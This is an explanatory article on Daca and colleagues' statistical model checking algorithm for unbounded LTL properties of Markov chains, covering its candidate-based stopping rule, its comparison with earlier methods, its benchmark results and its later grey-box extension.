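# Faster statistical model checking for unbounded temporal properties (Daca, Henzinger, Křetínský and Petrov)

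## Why is it hard to check properties without a time limit by simulation?

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how likely a system with random behaviour is to satisfy some property by simulating the system many times and checking the property on each simulation. *Faster statistical model checking for unbounded temporal properties* (Przemysław Daca, Thomas Henzinger, Jan Křetínský and Tatjana Petrov, 2016) gives an SMC algorithm for properties with no limit on the number of steps, such as "a failure never occurs". The algorithm works even when the user knows very little about the system. The paper appeared at the TACAS conference, and a journal version with full proofs followed in ACM Transactions on Computational Logic in 2017.

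The alternative to simulation is to calculate the probability numerically from a complete description of the system. Younes and Simmons (2006) point out in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* that such techniques tend to scale poorly, because the number of states explodes as a model grows. They also cannot be used on a system that the user can only observe from outside.

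### Markov chains and where their runs end

A Markov chain is a system with finitely many states that moves from each state to the next with fixed probabilities. A run is the infinite sequence of states it passes through. Daca and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small chain in which every run starts in a state s. With probability 0.5, the run reaches a goal state r, which is followed by m more states. Otherwise, it enters a state t and then moves forever between t and another state u, sometimes staying in the same state for a step. Such a run could begin s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u, u, t.

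The set {t, u} is a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), which is a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run never leaves once inside. With probability 1, a run in a finite chain eventually enters a BSCC and then visits each of its states infinitely often. This is because a run that keeps returning to a state will eventually take every transition out of it, however improbable. The run therefore cannot stay forever in a set that has an exit, and once it is in a BSCC, it keeps visiting every state there.

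Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing properties of infinite runs. Its formulas combine statements about single states using operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". "Eventually r" is true of a run that reaches r at some point, and "always eventually u" is true of a run that visits u infinitely often. Both are unbounded properties because neither limits the number of steps. If a property depends only on what happens infinitely often, the BSCC in which a run ends determines whether the run satisfies it. For example, a run that ends in {t, u} satisfies "always eventually u" with probability 1.

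### Ordinary statistical model checking

SMC usually tests whether the probability of a property is above some threshold p. Each simulated run gives one result, like a toss of a biased coin. If the true probability is almost exactly p, no reasonable number of runs is enough to tell which side of p it is on. The user therefore sets an indifference region from p − ε to p + ε, within which either verdict is acceptable, and two error bounds, α and β. The test must answer yes with probability at least 1 − α when the true probability is at least p + ε, and no with probability at least 1 − β when the true probability is at most p − ε.

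Daca and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test does not fix the number of runs beforehand. After each run, it compares how probable the results so far would be if the true probability were p − ε with how probable they would be if it were p + ε. Once one of these probabilities is sufficiently larger than the other, sampling stops and the test accepts the hypothesis that fits the results better.

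For example, let p be 0.5 and let ε, α and β all be 0.01. Each success then moves the ratio of the two figures by a factor of 51/49 in one direction, and each failure moves it by the same factor in the other. The usual stopping values are 99 and 1/99, which give error rates close to the chosen α and β. The test therefore ends as soon as the numbers of successes and failures differ by 115. This takes 115 runs for a property that holds on every run, about 575 on average for one with probability 0.6, and about 13,000 on average for one with probability exactly 0.5, in the middle of the indifference region.

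This calculation does not depend on the number of states. Daca and colleagues compare it to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample, not the population. In their experiments, three versions of a Bluetooth model each took 243 runs, although the smallest had 149,000 states and the others had at least 569,000.

So the obstacle is the length of the runs, not their number. If the property is that a run reaches r within 1,000 steps, simulating 1,000 steps is enough to decide every run, and the user needs to know nothing about the chain. Without the limit, a run still satisfies the property as soon as it reaches r, but a run that has not reached r after a million steps might do so later. For "a failure never occurs", a finite simulation can show that a run violates the property but not that it satisfies it. For "always eventually u", no finite beginning of a run can prove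 or disprove the property.

### The exit that no simulation has shown

The run that begins s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u, u, t has taken four transitions from t and four from u, and it looks stuck in these two states. But it could begin the same way if u also had a rare transition to r. The run would then keep returning to u until it took that transition, which would eventually happen with probability 1. Every run would therefore reach r, and the correct answer would be 1 instead of 0.5.

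Longer simulation does not solve this problem. If the exit has probability one in a million, a run that visits u a million times still misses it with a probability of about 37%, and the exit could be even rarer. No procedure that only observes runs can keep its error bounds on every chain. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, with an indifference region of 0.1 on either side and error bounds of 1%. On the chain without the exit, the procedure must answer no, and it must eventually stop. Let N be large enough that the procedure simulates more than N steps, over all runs together, in at most 1% of cases. Now add an exit from u to r with probability 0.01/N. In N steps, the exit shows up in at most 1% of cases. Otherwise the data are exactly what the original chain would have produced, so the procedure still answers no at least 97% of the time, although the right answer is now yes.

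A guarantee therefore needs some knowledge of the chain, such as p_min, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01 and {t, u} has an exit, the probability that the run above would not have taken it is at most 0.99^4, or about 96%. The run is therefore very weak evidence that no exit exists, but the evidence gets stronger with every further visit, and the stopping rule of Daca and colleagues uses this fact.

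### What earlier methods had to know

In 2004, Thomas Hérault and colleagues suggested trying longer and longer simulations, but gave no rule for when to stop. Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha proposed the first solution in 2005. They would end a run at any state from which r cannot be reached, and find such states by starting a second batch of simulations there. To make sure these simulations ended, they stopped each one with a small probability at every step. According to the journal version of Daca and colleagues, Younes and Simmons noticed that this works only on chains without loops. He, Jennings and colleagues (2010) report the same restriction, and add that the method relies on a parameter that the user is unlikely to set correctly. The restriction is severe because the difficulty with unbounded properties hardly arises in chains with no loops apart from final states in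 which a run stands still. A run in such a chain comes to rest after at most as many steps as there are states.

*Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2010) describes two methods. One uses random termination, ending each main simulation with some probability p_term at every step. If p_term is too high, runs end before they reach r and the estimate is wrong. A safe value is at most 1 − λ, where λ is the chain's second largest eigenvalue, which depends on all the transition probabilities and measures how slowly the chain settles into its long-run behaviour. Computing λ is as hard as the verification problem itself. The safe value can also be tiny. For one chain of only 41 states that Daca and colleagues tested, 1 − λ is less than one in a million, so a run with a safe p_term lasts over a million steps on average. With p_term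 at one in a thousand, the method gave a wrong answer. Even if λ is known, the guarantee holds only in the limit of ever more runs. A 2008 method by Richard Lassaigne and Sylvain Peyronnet also requires λ. It replaces the unbounded property with one that has a time limit, and λ is needed to know how large a limit is sufficient.

The other method of Younes, Clarke and Zuliani requires the whole transition graph, which shows which states can follow which. A program can use the graph to find all states from which r is unreachable, and a run can stop when it reaches one of them. This is sound, and it suits large chains whose graph has a compact symbolic representation. For other large chains, analysing the graph becomes the bottleneck, and for an unknown system there is no graph to analyse. A method by He and colleagues also starts from the graph. It gives all transitions out of a state equal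 probability, which reduces the unbounded property to one with a time limit. Because this changes the probabilities, the method can tell whether the original property has a probability above zero, but not how large that probability is.

In 2009, Diana El Rabih and Nihal Pekergin instead used "perfect simulation", a technique for sampling from a chain's long-run distribution. It applies only to ergodic chains, in which every run visits every state again and again, so "eventually r" has probability 1 anyway. None of these methods covered all of LTL, and the survey *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) described the existing simulation-based results for LTL as incomplete.

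### Fixing the length of a run in advance

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, came closest to the goal of Daca and colleagues. Their algorithm learns about systems with choices by sampling them, and plain Markov chains are a special case. For a chain, it needs p_min and an upper bound on the number of states, written |S|. These two numbers are enough to calculate a run length that suffices for any chain that fits them.

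The reasoning goes as follows. If r is still reachable from the current state, then some path leads there in at most |S| steps. Each step on that path has probability at least p_min, so the whole path has probability at least p_min^|S|. A run that has not yet been to r, and still could get there, thus has at least this chance of succeeding within the next |S| steps. If it fails, it either has lost access to r for good or has the same chance again. After enough blocks of |S| steps, hardly any run remains undecided. Brázdil and colleagues show that the probability of reaching r for the first time after step T is at most τ, provided that

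T ≥ |S| · ln(2/τ) / p_min^|S|.

The number of steps required grows exponentially with the number of states because of the factor (1/p_min)^|S|. With p_min = 0.01 and ten states, this factor is 100^10, or 10^20. For τ = 0.01, the other factors raise the total to about 5 × 10^21 steps, which would take about 170,000 years at a billion simulated steps per second.

That is the length of one run. Daca and colleagues mistakenly refer to (1/p_min)^|S| "runs" in their introductory example, but the lemma counts steps, and their discussion of related work correctly describes the bound as one on the length of runs. The method of Brázdil and colleagues requires even longer runs to recognise that a run is trapped in a set of states. For the same ten states and an error of 1%, it requires more than 10^76 steps. Daca and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it ran out of time even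 on the smallest benchmarks.

The bound is so large because it must hold for the worst chain with the given p_min and |S|, one in which a run can reach r only by a long series of one-in-a-hundred steps. Few real systems are like this. In the small chain above, the m states behind r have no effect on a run that is circling between t and u, yet each of them multiplies the bound by 100. A length fixed before the run starts can't depend on which states the run visits.

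| Method | Required knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues, 2005 | A parameter that is hard to choose | Valid only for chains without loops |
| Lassaigne and Peyronnet, 2008 | Second eigenvalue | Approximation by a property with a time limit |
| El Rabih and Pekergin, 2009 | That the chain is ergodic | Long-run distribution |
| Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, random termination | Second eigenvalue | Asymptotic guarantee only |
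| Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, reachability analysis | Whole transition graph | Error bounds for reaching a goal |
| He and colleagues | Whole transition graph | Whether the probability is above zero |
| Brázdil and colleagues | p_min and a bound on the number of states | Error bounds for LTL, with impractically long runs |
| Daca and colleagues | p_min | Error bounds for LTL |

p_min is easier to obtain than an eigenvalue or a complete graph. In models of chemical reactions, bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. For a model written in the input language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the user can read p_min from the program text without constructing any states. Any lower bound on p_min also works, although a lower bound requires longer runs the further it is below the true value. p_min often stays the same as the system grows and its number of states increases.

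## How does the algorithm decide that a simulation can stop?

During each simulation, the algorithm records the states and transitions that have occurred so far. It stops the run once the recorded states include a set that looks like a BSCC and the run has visited every state in that set so many times that, given p_min, it would almost certainly have found any exit.

### Candidates

The graph of a path has a node for each state on the path and an arrow for each transition taken. If the states visited in the latest part of the path form a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) of this graph, that set of states is the candidate. Every state in the set can then be reached from every other by transitions the run has already taken, and no transition taken so far leaves the set.

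The run from the example above begins s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u. Its graph contains the transitions s→t, t→u, u→t and t→t, so the candidate is {t, u}. The set {t} is not a candidate, because the run has already left it. The graph still lacks the transition u→u, which the run takes in its next step. This omission does not affect the stopping rule, which requires only the right set of states, not every transition inside it.

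The candidate changes as the run goes on. When the run enters a state for the first time, there is no candidate, because the run has not yet found a way back to that state. When it returns to a state it had left behind, the states that can now reach one another merge into a new candidate. A run in a chain with |S| states has at most 2|S| − 1 candidates, of which up to |S| are single states with a transition to themselves and up to |S| − 1 are mergers. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020), in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*, use the same candidates to decide when to restart a running system. They give data structures that track the candidate and its visits in time of order n log n for a path of n steps.

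### The chance of mistaking a set for a BSCC

A candidate is a k-candidate if each of its states occurs at least k times in the part of the path that covers the candidate, and the last state of the path occurs at least k + 1 times. The last state needs an extra visit because k counts the steps taken from each state, and the path has not yet taken a step from its final visit. On the path stuttutu, the run has taken four steps from t and two from u, so {t, u} is a 2-candidate but not a 3-candidate.

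Daca and colleagues prove that if a set K is not a BSCC, a run that starts in K turns it into a k-candidate with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. The states of a candidate can all reach one another, so if K is not a BSCC, some state in K has a transition that leads out of K. For K to become a k-candidate, the run has to leave that state at least k times without taking that transition. It avoids the transition each time with probability at most 1 − p_min, and k times in a row with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k.

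The exit may also lead to an unexplored part of the same BSCC, so the bound also covers the mistake of stopping inside a BSCC before the run has visited all of it. This matters because r could be in the unvisited part.

In their introductory example, Daca and colleagues write that {t, u} is a BSCC with probability at least 1 − (1 − p_min)^4. Strictly speaking, this bound describes the procedure, since {t, u} either is a BSCC or is not. The term (1 − p_min)^4 limits how often a run would stay in {t, u} for that long if the set had an exit. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, makes a similar point about the probability that a partly observed run will satisfy a property. If the chain is unknown, this probability is defined only if the chain was drawn at random from a known distribution, but engineers design systems rather than drawing them at random.

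### Visits that do not count

The algorithm has to apply the bound to whichever set becomes the candidate, but the bound can fail once we condition on the set having become the candidate. Suppose a chain starts in x, moves from x to y or to a dead end z with probability 0.5 each, and always returns from y to x. The set {x, y} is not a BSCC, because the run can leave it for z. But if the run reaches y, it is certain to return to x, and the path xyx makes {x, y} a 1-candidate. So if {x, y} becomes the candidate, it is a 1-candidate with probability 1, while the bound (1 − p_min)^1 is 0.5. The step from x to y is no evidence against an exit from x, because {x, y} could not have become the candidate without that step.

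Daca and colleagues therefore start counting only when the set becomes the candidate. It is a strong k-candidate if each of its states occurs at least k times from then on, and the run's last state occurs at least k + 1 times. On stuttutu, {t, u} becomes the candidate at the second t, so only ttutu counts, starting with that t. The run leaves u only once in this part, so {t, u} is a strong 1-candidate. Because the next step of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, the run behaves from the start of the count like a new run beginning in that state. The bound (1 − p_min)^k thus applies to strong k-candidates regardless of what happened earlier.

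The chain with x and y is also a counterexample to a lemma in the conference paper. Daca and colleagues stated the bound there for runs that reach a given state of K at any point, and the runs that reach y violate it. In the journal version, they restate the bound for runs that start in K and credit Manfred Jaeger of Aalborg University with finding a mistake in the earlier lemma. The theorems still hold because the corrected lemma is enough to prove them.

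### An unknown number of false candidates

A run can pass through many false candidates before it reaches a BSCC, and the algorithm could stop too early at any of them. For example, a chain might have 1,000 states in a row, where the run stays in each state with probability 0.99 and moves on to the next with probability 0.01. If the algorithm always required 757 visits, the probability of stopping wrongly would be about 0.0005 at any one of these states, but about 0.39 over the whole row.

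The algorithm cannot divide its permitted error equally between the candidates because it does not know how many there will be. Instead, if δ is the permitted error for the whole run, it allows an error of δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the next, and δ/2^i for the i-th. However many candidates appear, these errors add up to at most δ. The i-th candidate must therefore be a strong k_i-candidate, where

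k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min)),

rounded up to a whole number.

With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first candidate needs about 757 visits to each state, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 1,377. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds only about 690 visits. Reducing p_min has a much larger effect, because the number of visits is almost inversely proportional to it. With p_min = 0.001 and δ still at 0.001, the first candidate needs about 7,600.

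The error δ applies to each candidate's entire lifetime, so the algorithm can repeat the test after every step without increasing the error. The algorithm also stops with probability 1, because the count for the BSCC where the run ends eventually exceeds any fixed k_i.

The proof works for any sequence of errors that adds up to at most δ. For runs with many candidates, making the error for the i-th candidate proportional to 1/i² is more efficient than halving it each time. The second to fifth candidates then need slightly more visits, but all later ones need fewer. With the same p_min and δ, the thousandth candidate would need about 2,100 visits to each state instead of about 69,700.

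### If p_min is wrong

All of this depends on p_min being a true lower bound. Suppose the user sets it to 0.01 but the real exit has probability 0.001. A run that takes 757 steps from the exit state misses the exit with a probability of about 47%, although the algorithm was supposed to be wrong on at most 0.1% of runs. If the exit leads from u to r in the example above, every run would eventually reach r. Half of the runs enter {t, u}, and the algorithm could stop nearly half of those before they reach r. Its estimate could then be as low as 0.77 instead of 1, and more runs would not correct the error.

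A user who is unsure of p_min can choose a lower value, but this makes the runs longer. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, also assume a known lower bound and consider this assumption relatively light in many realistic cases.

The algorithm needs more visits to each state when many components of a system make random choices in the same step, because their probabilities multiply and make p_min small. In one benchmark of Daca and colleagues, a model of Herman's self-stabilisation protocol with 17 processes, p_min is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 2⁻¹⁷, the probability of one particular outcome of 17 fair coin tosses. With δ = 0.001, the first candidate then needs about a million visits to each state.

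Without a value for p_min, only a weaker guarantee is possible. Esparza and colleagues consider a controller that can reset a system and should eventually stop doing so, leaving the system in a run that satisfies a given property. The controller resets the system when a candidate that violates the property has enough visits, and as with k_i, the required number rises with each new candidate. If p_min is unknown, the controller also raises the requirement after every reset, so that it eventually becomes high enough for the true p_min. If the property has a probability above zero, then with probability 1 the controller resets only finitely often and the last run satisfies the property. But nobody can tell whether a given reset was the last, so this guarantee gives no error bound for a verdict after a finite time.

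### From single runs to a verdict

For the property "eventually r", the algorithm answers yes as soon as a run reaches r, and this answer is always correct. If the current candidate passes the test first, the algorithm answers no. The probability that it does so when the run could still reach r is at most δ. If P is the true probability of reaching r, the algorithm therefore answers yes with probability between P − δ and P. For "a failure never occurs", the user can treat the failure as r and swap the answers. The only possible error is then the dangerous one, counting a run as free of failures when a failure was still possible.

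Each simulation starts with an empty graph, so the answers are independent, as the sequential test requires. The test only has to allow for the bias. The probability of a yes is at least p + ε − δ if P is at least p + ε, and at most p − ε if P is at most p − ε. Daca and colleagues therefore use p + ε − δ and p − ε as the test's two thresholds, and the error bounds α and β still hold for the original question.

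This correction adds few runs. In the earlier example, with p = 0.5 and ε, α and β all 0.01, a δ of 0.001 moves the upper threshold from 0.51 to 0.509. A property that holds on every run then takes 121 runs instead of 115. Daca and colleagues require δ to be smaller than ε, but it does not have to shrink as the number of runs grows, because it is an error per run.

### Properties in linear temporal logic

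For other LTL properties, the algorithm also needs to determine whether a run that ends in a given BSCC satisfies the formula. A standard construction turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one state at a time. Its current state and the statements that are true in the state it reads determine its next state. The automaton has one or more pairs (E, F) of sets of its states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits F infinitely often and E only finitely often.

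For "eventually always a", two automaton states are enough. The automaton is in state q₁ if a was true in the last state it read, and in q₀ if a was false. With the single pair E = {q₀} and F = {q₁}, it accepts exactly those runs on which a is false only finitely often. The set E is necessary because no deterministic automaton that accepts whenever it visits F infinitely often can express this property. Such an automaton would have to visit F during every sufficiently long stretch in which a is true, so it would also accept a run in which a becomes false for one step after each such stretch, infinitely many times.

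The algorithm simulates the chain and updates the automaton after each step. Together they form a Markov chain, the product, whose states are pairs of a chain state and an automaton state. Since the automaton makes no random choices, each transition of the product has the same probability as the chain's transition, and p_min does not change. However, the product can have considerably more states than the chain. Fischer notes that the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

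A BSCC of the product is accepting if, for some pair (E, F), it contains an automaton state from F and none from E. A run that enters an accepting BSCC satisfies the formula with probability 1, and a run that enters any other BSCC violates it with probability 1. The probability that a run satisfies the formula is therefore the probability that it reaches an accepting BSCC.

Fischer gives an example for "eventually always a". Some runs of a small chain end up moving between states d and e, and a is true in both. Other runs end up moving between f and g, and a is true only in f. A run could stay in f forever and satisfy the formula, but this has probability 0. In the product, d and e form an accepting BSCC, while f and g belong to one that is not accepting.

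The algorithm simulates the product until a candidate passes the test, and answers yes if that candidate is accepting. No run can end early with a certain yes, as a run that reaches r can, and the algorithm can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a is true in t but false in u. A run that stays in t for a long time before its first visit to u has the candidate {t}, which looks accepting, so the algorithm may wrongly answer yes. In another chain, a false candidate might include a state where a is false but have an undiscovered exit to a BSCC where a is always true. The algorithm may then wrongly answer no.

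The probability of a yes can therefore differ from the true probability by up to δ in either direction, so the algorithm moves both thresholds of the sequential test inwards by δ, to p + ε − δ and p − ε + δ. In the example with p = 0.5, they are 0.509 and 0.491.

### Long-run averages

Daca and colleagues also extend the method to mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step when each state carries a reward between 0 and 1. Once a run is in a BSCC C, the average depends on the transition probabilities within C, which the algorithm estimates from how often the run takes each transition. If each estimate is within ξ of the true value, the error in the average is at most ζ = (1 + ξ/p_min)^(2|C|) − 1, where |C| is the number of states in C. The conference paper cites earlier work for this bound, and the journal version adds a proof, which takes a known result about discounted rewards and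 lets the discounting tend to zero. Both versions give 2|C|ξ as an approximation of ζ for small ξ, but the correct approximation is 2|C|ξ/p_min. The algorithm uses the exact formula, which requires very precise estimates when p_min is small. With the experimental settings ζ = 0.08 and δ = 0.011, a two-state BSCC and p_min = 0.01, the algorithm needs 587 visits to each state to recognise the BSCC if it is the first candidate, but about 96 million to estimate its average reward.

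## How fast is it, and on which systems does it struggle?

In tests by Daca and colleagues, the algorithm was often faster than methods that use far more knowledge of the system, but it ran out of time on a chain of 39 states that PRISM solves in two seconds. Its running time depends less on the size of the chain than on how long a run takes to reach the goal or, if it never does, how hard it is to explore the BSCC that the run enters.

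### Reaching a goal state

Daca and colleagues built the algorithm into PRISM and ran it on PRISM's standard benchmarks, which model communication and security protocols, distributed algorithms and fault-tolerant systems. They added tandem and gridworld, two models with large BSCCs from earlier papers, and two families of artificial chains. In each test, the program had to decide whether the probability of reaching a goal was above a threshold, with α, β and ε set to 0.01 and δ to 0.001. It had 15 minutes and 5 GB of memory, and the times are averages over five repetitions.

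Three other methods ran on the same models. Random termination ended a run with probability 0.0001 at each step. Like the new algorithm, it did not use the transition graph. The other two, sampling after graph analysis and PRISM's numerical method, used the complete model. The numbers in brackets in the table are the parameters that set a model's size.

| Model | States | Daca and colleagues | Random termination | Sampling after graph analysis | PRISM's numerical method |
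|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bluetooth(10) | over 569,000 | 5.0 s | 109.2 s | time-out | time-out |
| gridworld(500) | 750 million | 5.8 s | 109.4 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| eql(20,20) | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31.4 s | time-out | time-out | time-out |
| brp(10K,10K) | over 40 million | 89.2 s | 15.8 s | time-out | time-out |
| herman(21) | 2.1 million | 570.0 s | time-out | 505.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Artificial chain with BSCCs of 500 states | 6,002 | 431.0 s | 218.6 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |
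| Artificial chain with setbacks | 39 | time-out | time-out | 74.8 s | 2.0 s |

The algorithm was faster than random termination on 29 of the 35 models and faster than the numerical method on 25. The second comparison is slightly uneven because the numerical method computes the probability, while the sampling methods only decide whether it is above or below the threshold and may be wrong 1% of the time.

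The new algorithm's advantage over random termination depends partly on the termination probability. At 0.0001, random termination cuts off about one in eight bluetooth(10) runs before they reach the goal, and it needed 9,827 runs, compared with 243 for the new algorithm. At 0.00001, random termination needed only 932 runs and took 15.0 seconds. But at that probability it timed out on crowds(8,20), a model of an anonymity protocol, which took 38.2 seconds at 0.001. Daca and colleagues chose 0.0001 by trying values until the answers were correct, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

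On brp(10K,10K), a model of a file transfer protocol, random termination is faster because it ends runs earlier. Daca and colleagues check for a finished candidate only every 1,000 steps, to save time, and their average run on this model took 61,999 steps. This suggests that nearly every run reached a BSCC without meeting the goal. Random termination ends such runs after 10,000 steps on average and counts them as failures, which happens to be right. Because each BSCC has one state and p_min is 0.01, recognising one with the stopping rule adds only about 757 steps to a run of some 61,000.

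### When a run has to explore its whole BSCC

Large BSCCs don't slow the algorithm down as long as runs reach the goal before they have to explore one. The model tandem(2K) has a BSCC of more than 501,000 states, yet the algorithm took only 3.4 seconds, with runs of about 2,000 steps. On gridworld(500), most of the 998 BSCCs contain no goal, but runs rarely enter them. The largest has 250,000 states, and with p_min at 0.001, a run that got stuck there would need about 7,600 visits to each state, or nearly two billion steps.

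For other LTL properties, a run can't stop at a goal, because the answer depends on the whole BSCC. When Daca and colleagues checked such a property on tandem(2K), their algorithm timed out, while the numerical method took 221 seconds. Because p_min is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, the algorithm needs about 155,000 visits to each state, or close to 80 billion steps for a single run.

A BSCC does not have to be large to cause trouble. Herman's protocol, which the herman models describe, runs on a ring of processes that each hold one bit. A process has a token if its bit equals its neighbour's. In every round, processes with a token choose a new bit at random, and the others copy their neighbour. The protocol has stabilised when only one token is left, and with 21 processes the states with one token form a BSCC of just 42 states. (Daca and colleagues list this model with 10 billion states, but that is its number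 of transitions, 3²¹ + 1. It has 2²¹ states.)

With 21 processes, p_min is 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, so an LTL check needs about 16 million visits to each of the 42 states, or about 670 million steps per run. At the speed of the bluetooth(10) runs, almost 70,000 steps per second, one run would take nearly three hours. The check timed out, while the numerical method took 2.0 seconds. Inside the BSCC, 11 visits to each state would be enough if the lower bound were 0.5, because a single token either stays or moves on, each with probability 0.5. The algorithm needs far more visits because it uses one p_min for the whole chain, and that value comes from states with many tokens, which the run has left and cannot return to.

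The 570 seconds for reaching a goal on the same model have a different cause. The 243 runs averaged only 46 steps, so PRISM simulated about 20 steps per second. Sampling after graph analysis was almost as slow, although the analysis took 0.1 seconds. Daca and colleagues suspected a bug in PRISM's sampling engine that affects all the sampling methods equally. Later measurements suggest that the cause is the number of possible next states, which grows exponentially with the number of tokens and reaches 2²¹ when all 21 processes have one.

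Daca and colleagues also report LTL results for 12 models on which at least one of the two methods finished. Their algorithm was faster on six and the numerical method on the other six. For mean payoff, their algorithm was faster on seven models and slower on five, but its answer was an interval of width 0.22, which is fairly wide for an average reward between 0 and 1.

Some of the mean-payoff times are too short for the algorithm as printed. On bluetooth(10), the algorithm's formula requires about 31 million visits to the final state in every run, but the whole test took 3.0 seconds. The program must take a shortcut. Most likely it skips the estimate when a BSCC has only one state, because the only transition then has probability 1.

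The artificial chains show the effects of depth and BSCC size separately. In one family, a run passes through N states, each of which it may repeat, and then enters a BSCC that is a ring of M states. With M fixed at 5, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the average run length roughly in proportion, from about 2,500 to 200,000 steps. With N fixed at 1,000, increasing M from 50 to 500 made the runs about 41 times as long.

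In the other family, a run is repeatedly set back as it moves through the chain, and the number of steps it needs doubles with each additional state. Runs took about 140,000 steps with 37 states and about 2.2 million with 41. Runs that used graph analysis were just as long, so the stopping rule does not cause this. However, keeping track of candidates makes each step slower, and at 39 states the algorithm exceeded its 15-minute limit, while sampling after graph analysis finished in 74.8 seconds.

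### A bound on the expected time

Daca and colleagues prove that the expected running time, for reaching a goal as well as for LTL, is at most

O(sim · k_(R+B) · B · T).

Here sim bounds the expected number of runs, R is the expected number of steps before a run enters a BSCC, and B is the size of the largest BSCC. T is the longest expected time to get from one state to another in the same BSCC. The remaining factor, k_(R+B), is the number of visits that the stopping rule requires for candidate number R + B.

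In the proof, a run takes at most B · T steps on average to visit all B states of its BSCC in some fixed order, and repeating this k times visits every state k times. The run visits at most R + B different states on average, so it has fewer than 2(R + B) candidates, and the required number of visits grows only linearly with the number of candidates. For a threshold of 0.5 and the error bounds of the experiments, sim is about 53,000. This is four times the figure for an unbiased test, because the theorem sets δ to ε/2, which halves the distance between the test's two thresholds.

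T can become enormous. In the worst case, only one path leads from one state of the BSCC to another, and each of its steps has probability p_min. The general bound on T is therefore of order B/p_min^B, which is 10²¹ steps for ten states and p_min = 0.01. The run length that Brázdil and colleagues fix in advance contains a similar exponential term, but its exponent is the number of states in the whole chain. R can also become enormous, as it does in the chain with setbacks.

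Daca and colleagues compared the bound with measured run lengths. The bound predicted the effect of depth well, but it greatly overestimated the effect of BSCC size in the ring-shaped BSCCs, where no state is nearly as hard to reach as the worst case allows.

### Confirming a candidate from the model

In 2020, Daca and Křetínský, working with Pranav Ashok and Maximilian Weininger, judged the algorithm practical only for systems with small BSCCs and a p_min that is not too small. They proposed a remedy for users who have a model of the system. The program still simulates until a candidate appears, but then checks the model instead of simulating further. If no state in the candidate has a successor outside it, the candidate is a BSCC. The program examines only the candidate's states, so it doesn't have to build or analyse the rest of the chain.

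The program needs only the number of successors of each state, not which states they are. If t has two successors and u has three, then once a run has moved from t to two different states and from u to three, all inside the candidate, there can be no exit from t or u. The 2020 paper calls a system a grey box if the program is given the number of successors of each state, and a black box if the program can only sample the system and is given p_min. In a grey box, the number of visits no longer depends on p_min. The check also never accepts a false candidate, so the error δ disappears and only the error of the sequential test remains.

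The check adds time whenever the candidate is false, so the program runs it only every 100 steps, and only when the run has visited every state of the candidate at least twice. The researchers also considered having the program explore any missing successors directly, which would help if a BSCC contains states that runs rarely visit, but this did not help on the available benchmarks.

Daca et al. compared the two versions with a limit of 15 minutes and 1 GB of memory, taking the median of five repetitions. On most benchmarks the times were similar, because the runs either reached the goal without meeting a candidate or ended in a single-state BSCC. The original version was slightly faster on two models.

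On the herman models, the program checked whether the probability of ever reaching a state in which the first five bits are all 1 is below 0.05. Such states have tokens in places 2 to 5. A run that misses them ends up in the BSCC with one token, and the program has to recognise that BSCC. The original version timed out on every ring of 11 or more processes. With 11 processes and δ = 0.001, it needs about 15,600 visits to each of 22 states, or more than 340,000 steps for such a run. The grey-box version scaled much better to larger rings. It also scaled better than value iteration, a standard numerical method that repeatedly improves its estimates for all states and became very slow on the larger models.

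Knowing the successors does not help with every chain. If the whole chain is one large BSCC, each run may have to explore all of it. A numerical method analyses the chain once, and the 2020 paper recommends using one in that case. Chains whose runs circle for a long time before reaching any BSCC also remain hard for every simulation-based method.

### Other ways to handle long runs

Arora and Panduranga Rao (2019), in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, also combine simulation with an examination of part of the model. At each step of a run, their program checks with a small probability, 1% in their tests, whether fewer than k states are reachable from the current one. They set k to roughly the square root of the number of states. If the check succeeds, the program extracts this small part of the chain and calculates the exact probability of success from the current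 state. It adds that probability to its total, instead of the 0 or 1 that a complete run would give, and stores it for later runs.

This removes some of the randomness from the estimate, and Arora and Panduranga Rao found that about 70% of the usual number of runs gave the same accuracy. But the program needs the entire chain in explicit form. On randomly generated sparse chains, it was faster than ordinary sampling when it was given the number of states reachable from each state, and slightly slower when it had to compute those numbers along the way. The effort is worthwhile when a user checks several properties of the same chain, because the stored results can be reused.

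Arora and Panduranga Rao call the algorithm of Daca and colleagues the closest to their own, but did not test against it. They compared theirs with numerical model checking, which was slower in every case, and with sampling that cuts every run off at a maximum length. Their own runs have the same limit. They prove accuracy only relative to ordinary sampling, so the proof does not rule out errors from runs that would have succeeded after the cut-off. The grey-box version of Daca and colleagues' algorithm needs no such limit and uses less information.

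*Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* questions the reliance on p_min. It argues that a lower bound is a light assumption when every transition is reasonably likely, but that systems with unknown and sometimes very small probabilities are much harder to handle. One of its two methods requires knowing which transitions are possible, but no bound on their probabilities, and learns a chain that is accurate for all properties of a temporal logic.

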